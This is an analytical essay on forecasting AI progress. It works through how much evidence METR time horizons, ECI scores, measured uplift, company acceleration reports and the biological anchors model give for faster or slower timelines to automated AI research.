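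The 80% horizon doesn't provide a second, independent observation either. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) points out that a two-parameter curve can't fit high and low success rates separately. A system that improves on tasks it passes only 20% of the time can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon. Multiplying a likelihood ratio from the 50% horizon by one from the 80% horizon would count much of the evidence twice.

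An error with a known direction needs different treatment from scatter. Suppose the correct horizon is 30% below the published one, which makes the published figure 0.36 too high on the log scale. If the total scatter is 0.5 and the published result is exactly on the fast trend, the likelihood ratio is 5 for a forecaster who accepts the figure and 1.4 for one who corrects it. The correction is unnecessary if the trend line was fitted to figures with the same bias, because the prediction and the result are then too high by the same amount. That condition doesn't hold for Opus 4.6, whose corrections are larger than those for earlier systems. A forecaster who is unsure about the correction should draw a value for it in every run.

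### Equal multiples of the horizon

Nguyen and Fithian built two statistical models that don't require difficulty to rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the first, a flexible curve called a spline converts human time into difficulty, and all 26 AI systems share the same spline and slope. The second comes from item-response theory, the method that test designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. This model gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the spline, and allows for similarities within a task family and between repeated attempts.

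They tested the models by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. They compared them with a logistic model in which every system has the same slope. Barry had found that this version predicts better than METR's standard one. Both new models had better average scores on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these systems' estimated horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

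These systems are in the nearly flat region between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small gain in capability or a small measurement error can multiply the horizon by five. For example, if an error in measured capability normally moves the horizon by 0.35 on the log scale, the same error moves it by 1.05 where difficulty rises only a third as fast. The likelihood ratio between two trends 0.89 apart then falls from 25 to 1.4.

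That calculation applies to hypotheses about the horizon itself, such as "it doubles every four months". If the hypotheses are about capability, the flat region spreads their predicted horizons apart by the same factor of three, and the ratio is still 25. Changing the scale doesn't affect a likelihood ratio as long as the forecaster converts both the predictions and the errors.

Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their estimates of each system's overall capability. The rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. METR's figures may therefore work better as a capability scale than as a number of hours. For the strongest systems, all the models give nearly the same curves, so the flat region matters little for current measurements. But nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond 30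 hours, and another flat stretch there would make horizons rise sharply with little change in capability.

### Results beyond the longest tasks

When a system passes most of the longest tasks, the data give only a lower bound on its horizon. Given METR's 16-hour limit, a published figure of, say, 40 hours is best read as "at least 16 hours". The likelihood is then the model's probability of a horizon of at least 16 hours.

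How much this reveals depends on where the predictions are. With a total scatter of 0.7:

| Fast prediction | Slow prediction | Probability of at least 16 hours, fast | Probability of at least 16 hours, slow | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 8.2 hours | 0.63 | 0.17 | 3.7 |
| 128 hours | 52 hours | 0.999 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The two trends' predictions differ by the same factor in both rows. In the second row, both trends predict a result far beyond the limit, so reaching it is almost no evidence for one trend over the other. A result below 16 hours would favour the slow trend by about 30 to 1, but it would be so unlikely under both trends that the forecaster should first suspect a measurement error.

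Leaving out results above the limit is worse than recording them as "at least 16 hours", because the remaining results would come only from weaker systems. The published results may already be skewed in this way. In August 2026 METR had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says that it has limited capacity and publishes an estimate once it is confident in it. It is harder to be confident in an estimate above 16 hours, so a missing figure might be slight evidence of a high one.

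Benchmarks with a maximum score have a similar problem. Tim H noted the difficulty of choosing a cut-off for perfect scores in the ECI, which a forecaster who knows the number of questions can avoid. On a 50-question test, a system with a 98% chance of answering each question correctly gets them all right with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, compared with 0.78 for a system with a 99.5% chance. A perfect score therefore favours the stronger system by only 2.1 to 1, assuming that the questions are independent and the answer key has no mistakes. Those two systems would be almost 7 ECI points apart on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21.

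### METR's series after May 2026

The last point in METR's original series is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May 2026 together with the warning about 16 hours. METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure such models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for the original estimates had taken people 8 hours or less.

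METR resumed on 20 November, when Kinniment and colleagues published new capability results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes an updated plot that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the systems are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

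A forecaster shouldn't simply attach the new points to the old line, because the human times for the new long tasks are estimates and a test that requires more judgement measures something slightly different. The usual way to join two series is to compare systems that appear in both and include the uncertainty of the link in the measurement error. METR made a smaller change in January 2026, when it re-estimated 14 of its 33 systems on an enlarged task set and reported that the new figures were generally within the old intervals. A re-estimate of an old system replaces the earlier figure rather than adding an observation.

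During the gap, METR still assessed new systems but relied on other evidence. On 23 September METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of information from Anthropic and the system's performance on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. It also thought that the system probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development. To use such a verdict, a forecaster has to estimate how likely METR was to reach it under each hypothesis. If the chances were 80% under fast growth and 60% under slow growth (invented numbers), the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3.

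### Errors that successive systems share

METR tests successive systems on largely the same tasks, using the same human completion times. If those times are too long, every system's measured horizon is too high. Two results above the trend are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if their errors were independent.

Suppose each result has a total scatter of 0.7, and half of the variance comes from an error that all the systems share. If *n* systems on average land exactly on the fast trend, with the two trends always 0.89 apart, *s²* in the formula becomes the shared variance plus the separate variance divided by *n*:

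| Systems measured | Ratio if errors are independent | Ratio if half the variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 25 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.0 |

An unlimited number of systems would provide only as much evidence as two independent ones. In a Monte Carlo model, the simplest way to allow for the shared error is to draw it once per run and add it to every published result in that run.

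Shared errors weaken evidence about growth much less, because they cancel when the forecaster subtracts one log horizon from another. This is why ErnestScribbler found large possible errors in the horizons but only small ones in the doubling times.

An error does not cancel when it affects one system more than another. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. The rise to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 1.3 doublings, which looks like extremely fast growth. Counting only private tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about seven hours but should barely change Opus 4.5's, so the rise is only about half a doubling. One unusually strong result on a few research tasks could account for most of the apparent acceleration.

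### Uncertainty ranges for the ECI

Emilia Álvarez and Barry described the ECI's new statistical model on 4 November 2026. The model is Bayesian, so it produces a probability distribution for each system's capability. Epoch AI says this gives "better-justified uncertainty estimates" and allows direct comparisons between systems.

A separate figure for measurement error is useful for likelihood ratios because a forecaster who used one scatter for every system would give poorly measured systems too much weight. In the earlier ECI example, fast growth predicted a score of 176 and slow growth predicted 169. If the trend scatter is 3 points and Epoch AI's range for a new system corresponds to a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined standard deviation is 3.6 points, and a score of 176 favours fast growth by 6.6 to 1. For a system with few benchmark results, the measurement error might be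 4 points. The combined standard deviation would then be 5 points, and the same score would favour fast growth by only 2.7 to 1. The values of 3, 2 and 4 points are illustrative.

Direct comparisons help because the errors in two systems' scores are correlated. If a benchmark is harder than Epoch AI's model estimates, every system that took it is better than its score suggests. Suppose two systems' scores are 3 points apart and each has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors were independent, the higher-scoring system would be better with a probability of 86%. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the probability is 98%. Looking only at the two overlapping ranges would make the order seem much less certain than it is.

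A Bayesian range combines the test results with the model's prior assumptions, so it doesn't reflect measurement error alone. The prior hardly matters for a system with many scores, but with only a few it can pull the estimate towards the model's prior prediction. A forecaster who treats that estimate as a raw measurement then counts the prior as evidence. The range also depends on modelling choices, such as using a single scale for all abilities and the cut-off for perfect scores, so it will tend to be too narrow for systems near the top of many benchmarks.

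## Running models of automated AI research forward

A forecaster who extrapolates time horizons or ECI scores has to assume a pace of progress. Models of automated AI research calculate the pace instead, because it depends partly on AI itself. They include a feedback loop: as AI does more of the research tasks, human researchers concentrate on the ones it can't yet do and get more done, so algorithms improve faster and AI can take on still more tasks.

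Two things slow the loop. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and automating their work doesn't supply any. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further gain takes more research than the last. Progress speeds up only if the gains from automation outweigh both effects.

Every run of such a model gives the share of tasks automated, the uplift and the growth of effective compute for each year before the milestone. One model also uses company revenue. A forecaster can compare all of these with real figures, although AI companies hold most of the data.

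### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, like Cotra's model, bases the effective compute needed for full automation on comparisons with the brain. It adds a second parameter, the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of the tasks in AI research and AI that can do all of them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains how the model uses this gap. The share of software and hardware research tasks that AI can do, together with the compute available for experiments and for running AI workers, determines the amount of research. A standard economic model with diminishing returns then converts that research into better software. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything, would arrive in 2040.

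The size of the gap strongly affects near-term predictions. Suppose that AI has just reached 20%, that effective compute grows 13-fold a year (1.1 orders of magnitude), and that the automated share rises evenly with the logarithm of effective compute. With a gap of 2 orders of magnitude, the share is 64% after a year and 100% after 1.8 years. With a gap of 6 orders, it is 35% after a year and 100% after 5.4 years. The share a year from now is therefore good evidence about when full automation will arrive.

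The date when AI first reaches 20% automation is harder to interpret. If full automation needs 10³³ FLOP, AI reaches 20% at 10³¹ FLOP with the narrow gap but at 10²⁷ FLOP with the wide one. Early partial automation could therefore mean that full automation will also come early, or only that the gap is wide.

Epoch AI's GATE uses the same kind of compute requirement and the same division into tasks, but it also simulates the wider economy, whose growth feeds back into AI progress. A forecaster can therefore check the model's runs against economic data as well as research data. GATE's median settings give artificial general intelligence in 2034.

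### The AI Futures Model and its three anchors

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding until the automated coder arrives. In the second, AI gets better at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. The third covers progress from there to superintelligence and past it.

Because coding and taste are separate, an observation can be strong evidence about one milestone and weak evidence about another. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the AI models had never seen. The best attempts achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Although the test covered only one technique, this result would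 be surprising if AI were about to match the best researchers. It is weaker evidence about when an automated coder will arrive, because AI could automate coding without being able to discover such techniques.

The AI Futures Project's three ways of setting the effective compute that an automated coder needs work as follows:

- With time horizons, it extrapolates the horizon as a function of effective compute and guesses the horizon an automated coder would need.
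- With coding uplift, it enters today's uplift and the time in which the excess over 1 doubles. The part of the model that simulates coding has only one requirement consistent with both figures, so nobody has to guess the uplift at arrival. In the median case it comes out at 32.
- With revenue, it fits an exponential curve from the ECI to the leading AI company's annual revenue, and guesses the revenue at which an automated coder would exist. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points.

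The choice of anchor affects how much an observation counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong revenue figure has a 60% probability in early runs and 30% in late runs under the revenue anchor, and 45% in all runs under the other two anchors. If the revenue anchor has a 20% weight in both groups, the pooled probabilities are 48% and 42%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 2 under the revenue anchor alone to about 1.1.

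Another weakness of revenue as evidence is that the total across companies can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies grows 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. At those rates, the total's growth would have sped up anyway as Anthropic's share of it rose. A forecaster should therefore compare each company's revenue with its own trend. The AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's growth to slow and uses a median of 5- to 7-fold a year.

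### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The model that Thomas Kwa published through METR in February 2026 is small enough to write out in full:

rate of change of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × ln(C × S/E))

Here S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks, and σ is the logistic function.

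The feedback comes from the term L/(1 − f), where L is human labor and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. If AI does 75% of the tasks, people can put all their time into the other 25% and do four times as much work on them. The uplift to research as a whole, not just coding, is therefore 1/(1 − f). This assumes that people never wait for AI, and that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of another. In this model f approaches 100% but never reaches it, which is why Kwa forecasts 99% automation. In the AI Futures Model, the automation curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI reaches full automation at a finite capability.

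The exponents α and ζ control how much labour and compute contribute to research, and β controls how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is research output divided by S^β, so a higher β means that past progress slows future progress more.

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 25–50% |
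| 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| β | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Kwa describes these as basically educated guesses. The least familiar parameter is 1/v, which sets how much AI must improve to automate more work. Moving from 50% to 73% automation takes a 4.5-fold increase in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and a 67-fold increase if it is 4.2.

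The median date for 99% automation is 2032. High values of β and 1/v delay it most. Labour's share of the exponents has surprisingly little effect, because labour and compute both grow very fast in the model.

### What one year's uplift reveals

A simplified version of this model can be worked out by hand. It ignores the feedback and assumes that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, from 5-fold software growth multiplied by 2.6-fold compute growth. AI starts with 35% of tasks in January 2026, which gives an uplift of 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54.

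Uplift minus 1 equals f/(1 − f), the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks. In Kwa's second equation, this ratio is (C × S/E)^v, so a 13-fold increase in effective compute multiplies uplift minus 1 by 13^v.

| | Fast case (1/v = 1.5) | Slow case (1/v = 4.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the excess | 5.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Doubling time of the excess | 4.9 months | 13.6 months |
| Uplift in January 2027 | 0.54 × 5.5 + 1 ≈ 4 | 0.54 × 1.8 + 1 ≈ 2 |
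| Time to 99% automation | 3 years | 8.5 years |

At 99% automation the uplift is 100, so the excess has to grow from 0.54 to 99, a factor of about 184. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for coding uplift is almost exactly the doubling time in the fast case.

Suppose that measured uplift scatters around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.35 on the natural-log scale. This value is illustrative and probably too small, given how much the available measurements disagree. The predictions of 2 for the slow case and 4 for the fast case are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 apart on this scale, so measuring an uplift of 4 favours the fast case by exp(0.69²/(2 × 0.35²)), or about 7 to 1. Measuring 3 favours the fast case by only 1.4 to 1, because 3 is just above the log-scale midpoint of 2.8. Measuring 2 favours the slow case by 7 to 1.

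Since everything else is fixed, these are also the likelihood ratios between arrival in early 2029 and arrival in mid-2034. They depend heavily on knowing the starting point. Kwa's range for January 2026 runs from 25% to 50%, and its two ends give the following results:

| Share automated in January 2026 | Case | Uplift a year later | Years to 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Fast | 2.8 | 3.3 |
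| 50% | Fast | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| 25% | Slow | 1.6 | 9.3 |
| 50% | Slow | 2.8 | 7.5 |

The first and last rows have the same uplift in January 2027 but arrival dates more than four years apart. If the two starting points are equally likely, measuring an uplift of 4 favours fast over slow by only 1.5 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. Most of the evidence comes from how uplift grows, so a company would inform forecasters better by publishing two measurements made the same way than a single excellent one.

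Ignoring the feedback matters little over one year. With values near the middle of Kwa's ranges (α = 0.2, ζ = 0.7 and β = 0.65), more compute and more staff multiply research output by about 2.2 over the year. In the fast case, the rise in uplift from 1.54 to 4 multiplies it by another 4^0.2/1.54^0.2 ≈ 1.2. But software is five times as efficient by then, so each further gain takes 5^0.65 ≈ 2.8 times as much research. The growth rate of efficiency finishes the year about 5% below its starting value in the fast case and 17% below it in the slow case. AI help is mostly offsetting the growing difficulty of research, so a forecaster who expects automation to show up as a rising growth rate could miss it completely.

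### Evidence on uplift

The best evidence should come from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance which tasks a developer may use AI for. METR ran one with open-source developers in early 2025. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. The slowdown was partly due to their inexperience with AI, so that result is out of date, but their misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask developers how much AI speeds them up.

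METR's next trial found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR doesn't trust these results. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's reasons. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and these are likely the developers AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. It also couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. A larger sample would not fix the first two problems, because they affect who joins the trial.

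Surveys give higher figures. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI increased the value of people's work 1.4- to 2-fold and their speed 3-fold. The speed figure probably overstates the benefit, since people use AI for things that weren't worth doing before. On one question, respondents estimated a value multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The excess over 1 therefore more than tripled in the first year but is forecast to grow by only half in the second. The implied slowdown is sharper than even the one in Kwa's slow case, which suggests that people extrapolate uplift by adding rather than multiplying.

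Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect. In March 2026, their median estimate was that they produced 4 times as much as they would have without AI. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it objected to the sample size, question design and framing of an earlier staff survey. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor as the open-source developers, roughly 1.5, the true figure in March was about 2.7. A constant bias has little effect on estimates of growth, but this bias could easily grow as AI does more of the work and people have less idea how long it would have taken them.

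Kwa (2026) avoided self-reports and used Anthropic's figures for code. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used a standard production function in which output depends on both code and other work:

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

With half of the time spent on coding, the uplift is √8 ≈ 2.8. This assumes that code and other work are moderate substitutes, but the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions. If they are poor substitutes, researchers must have shifted time away from coding, so coding must have become 23 times faster to produce that much code. A smaller speed-up produces the same amount of code if they are good substitutes, because researchers then spend more time coding.

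The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing 8 by 1.8 gives 4.4, and a version of Kwa's calculation in which AI helps less with important code then gives an uplift of about 2. Researchers may also write code they barely need, because it takes little effort or because they enjoy it. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though other people at METR disagree.

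These figures and the 1/(1 − f) in Kwa's model measure different kinds of uplift. The code-based estimate is a *serial* uplift, as if each researcher worked 2.5 times as fast, while the model uses a *parallel* uplift, as if the company had more researchers. Ten researchers rarely achieve as much as one who works ten times as fast. Greenblatt, whom Kwa cites, estimates that research speed rises with serial uplift to the power 0.55, so doubling research speed takes a serial uplift of 3.5. In Kwa's model with α = 0.2, doubling it takes a parallel uplift of 2⁵ = 32. A forecaster who puts a survey answer into a model without checking which kind of uplift the model uses could be wrong by a factor of ten.

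### Anthropic and Google DeepMind in autumn 2026

Overall progress is better evidence than uplift because it reflects any remaining bottlenecks. METR staff tried to measure it by spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 people. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

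Most of the public case rests on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that part of the acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

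METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Google DeepMind had reached the opposite conclusion about itself a month earlier. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

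The models differ in how well they fit these results:

- A constant trend without feedback predicts Google's result. It can accommodate Anthropic's only by bringing in an outside cause, such as a new training method.
- Davidson's model and GATE predict little acceleration while AI does a small share of the tasks. At 20% automation, the rule in Kwa's model gives an uplift of only 1.25. Google's mixture of partial automation and steady progress is what the early part of such a run looks like.
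- Kwa's model also fits Google better. With middling settings, AI help makes overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast by October 2026. With the highest starting share, the steepest slope and the largest α, the figure is still only about 1.4.
- The AI Futures Model allows stronger feedback, because AI can eventually do all the coding and gets better at research taste too. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes a much smaller effect from automation before AI takes over all coding than in the project's earlier model, which points to a modest speed-up at first.

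Anthropic's result is therefore faster than a forecaster using these models would have expected, and informed people didn't expect it either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, although Anthropic's September estimate was at least 1.5.

A doubling of progress is also hard to reconcile with the estimates of uplift. Cotra calculated that it would take a serial uplift of 4 to 9, and the requirement may be nearer 10 by now, since faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but Kwa's estimate for the second quarter was 2.5. For uplift to have risen from 2.5 to around 10, its excess over 1 would have had to double about every two months between May and October. It seems more likely that Kwa's figure was too low, that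 progress hasn't fully doubled, or that research depends more on labour than these formulas assume.

### How far the two reports move the odds

To turn METR's result into a likelihood ratio, suppose for illustration that strong feedback predicts progress at 1.8 times the old rate and weak feedback predicts 1.2 times. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 on the log scale, and with that error a measurement of 1.9 favours strong feedback by almost 60 to 1. But the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of analysis. METR said that it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.33 and reduces the ratio to 2.6 to 1. If the right figure is 1.4 instead of 1.9, the evidence slightly favours weak feedback, by 1.2 to 1 with the same wider error.

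The wording of a company's report can matter as much as the statistics. In August, Anthropic's public report described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Read as "below 2", the public statement favours weak feedback by 1.5 to 1 under the same assumptions, because weak feedback makes a figure below 2 more likely. The 1.97 figure is also consistent with the public statement, but it favours strong feedback by 3 to 1.

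The likelihood ratio must also account for Google's report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR's finding had a 50% probability under strong feedback and a 10% probability under weak feedback, a ratio of 5. Suppose also that, given METR's finding, the probability of Google reporting no acceleration was 40% under strong feedback and 90% under weak feedback. The joint probabilities are then 20% and 9%, and the ratio falls to 2.2. The ratio should fall less if Google automated its research later than Anthropic did, because steady progress at Google would then be less surprising under strong feedback.

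In late November, DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's new chief credited the recovery of its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a safety report, and the chief of an AI company has reasons to make it whether or not it's true. But it makes a steady pace at Google less certain, so it moves the joint ratio partway back towards 5.

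Data that can be compared across companies would help more than another opinion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates inputs, such as the use of AI agents, from outputs, which include lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the ECI. Agent use and lines of code can grow many times over without much effect on progress, so growth in them is consistent with both strong and weak feedback. A capability index is closer to the effective compute in the models, and a series from several companies on one scale would show whether Anthropic's acceleration is real and whether others share it. To identify the cause, a forecaster would also need each company's compute and staffing, which is the kind of information Anthropic redacted.

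## What the biological anchors model predicts before transformative AI

Davidson's model is based on Cotra's biological anchors model, which leaves out AI's effect on research. Cotra's predicted dates depend only on how much computation it takes to train a transformative system and how much a developer can afford in a given year.

### The six anchors

Cotra estimated the requirement for someone who uses the algorithms of 2020. The human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and Cotra guessed that a transformative system would need about ten times as many for each subjective second, the time in which it processes as much as a person does in a second. For four of the anchors, the calculation is:

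training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon × number of horizons

The effective horizon is roughly how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. It differs from METR's time horizon. The number of horizons needed to train the system is proportional to its parameter count raised to the power 0.8.

Cotra called the effective horizon the largest source of uncertainty. A language model's next-word prediction can be scored immediately, but a system that has to learn new skills as efficiently as a person might need feedback over months or years. Rohin Shah, in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, summarised Cotra's estimates as centring on about 10³⁰ FLOP per second of horizon. A nine-hour horizon, or about 32,000 seconds, therefore needs about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

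| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Horizons of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Horizons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Horizons of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
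| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | No transformative AI this century | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies the human brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds. That gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. Machine learning needs far more examples than a child does, so Cotra raised the estimate about a thousandfold. The evolution anchor assumes 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with a brain like a tiny worm's that performs 10,000 FLOP per second, over 10¹⁶ seconds.

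### What a developer can afford

In the model, the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spending doubles every two years and the price of compute halves every two and a half, so a developer can afford 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2035. Every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, better algorithms also halve the compute needed to train a transformative model.

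The model also limits each trend. Spending can't exceed 1% of the largest economy's GDP, the price of computation can fall by at most a factor of about two million by 2100, and algorithms can improve by one to five orders of magnitude in total.

In the medium-horizon anchor, for example, the training requirement halves every two years, falling from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 5 × 10³³ by 2025. That is 13 million times what a developer can afford, a gap of about 24 doublings. Higher spending, lower prices and better algorithms together close 1.4 doublings a year, so the training run becomes affordable after 17 years, in 2042. The ceilings make the date somewhat later.

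The full model replaces the single estimate of required training compute with a probability distribution. For each year, it calculates the share of that distribution that falls below the amount of compute developers could afford. According to Epoch AI's summary, this share reaches 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 because she judged that the model's omitted reasons for earlier and later arrival roughly cancelled out.

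A forecaster can check three things before transformative AI arrives: how fast the inputs grow, whether training passes a low anchor without producing transformative AI, and what systems of a given size can do. Cotra forecast the inputs in detail but wrote very little about the abilities of smaller systems.

### The input forecasts against the record

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compares Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. The left column below comes from Cotra's own rates.

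| | Forecast growth per year, from 2025 | Observed growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.3- to 2.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. This looks like a slip, because 3.6 is the observed yearly growth of training compute alone. Cotra's rates multiply to growth of about 2.4 times a year, and Davidson's model originally used about 2.5.

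The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra on training compute, because the observed growth is from before 2025, and Cotra forecast a much faster rise for those years than for later ones. The forecast rise from AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP in 2019 to 4 × 10²⁶ in 2025 is about fourfold a year, very close to what happened. Epoch AI's *Model counts* puts the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 at "a few", so the forecast for that year was at most about four times too high.

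The slowdown Cotra projected after 2025 now looks doubtful. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concludes that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is probably feasible by 2030, while the biological anchors model doesn't project a run that large until 2035.

The model clearly failed on algorithmic efficiency. At its fastest rate, algorithms would have improved about 6-fold between 2020 and 2025, but growth of 3-fold a year would have improved them 243-fold. Cotra had said that this was the least researched of the model's four main components. The forecast relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that no system has yet done.

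That adjustment caused only a small part of the error. A halving time of 16 months would still have given only a 13-fold improvement in five years. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already found most of the savings.

Alexander argues that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the model's forecast very close to current ones. The medium-horizon anchor supports this, but only if the ceiling on algorithmic progress goes too:

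| Change to the model | Medium-horizon run affordable in |
|---|---|
| None | 2042 |
| 3-fold algorithmic progress, ceiling kept | 2043 |
| 3-fold algorithmic progress, no ceiling | 2032 |
| 3-fold algorithmic progress and 3.6-fold compute growth, no ceiling | 2030 |

For this anchor, the model limits the total improvement in algorithms between 2020 and 2100 to a factor of 1,000. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, they reach that limit in 2026, and all later progress must come from compute. The first row ignores the limit, which is why the second row gives a date one year later even though it assumes faster progress. Someone who had updated the growth rate each year but not the limit would still have been forecasting a date in the 2040s.

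### The 2025 update of Davidson's model

Alexander also cites John Crox, whose recalculation of Davidson's model moved the date of full automation of the economy from about 2040 to 2030. Faster growth in the inputs explains only part of this shift, since putting Epoch AI's growth rates into the model moved the date only to late 2034.

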